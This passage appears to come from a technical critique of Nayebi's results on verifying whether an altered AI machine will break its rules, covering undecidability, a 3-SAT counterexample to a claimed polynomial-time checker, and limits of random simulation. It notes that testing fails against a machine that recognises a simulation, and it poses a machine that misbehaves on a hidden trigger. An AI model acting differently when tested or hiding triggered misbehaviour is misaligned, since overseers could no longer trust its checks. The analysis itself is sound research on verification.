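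### Checking a machine that someone has altered

An attacker could remove the five values from a machine. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every machine altered this way, whether it will ever break the rules. The proof uses the same construction as HaltHarm. The altered machine can be very simple apart from the arbitrary program it runs, so the result does not depend on the machine being more capable.

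Nayebi then limits the question to a fixed number of steps. He claims that a checker that makes random choices can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. This claim is too strong if machines and their surroundings can be arbitrary programs. Suppose a machine receives a random guess at the solution to a 3-SAT problem and misbehaves exactly when the guess is right. The probability of a violation is zero if and only if the problem has no solution, so the checker would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does.

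Random simulation can answer an easier question, such as whether a machine has at least a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rules within 1,000 steps. It works like the 3,000 tests and has the same weakness if the machine can recognise a simulation. It also gives no information about what the machine does after those 1,000 steps.
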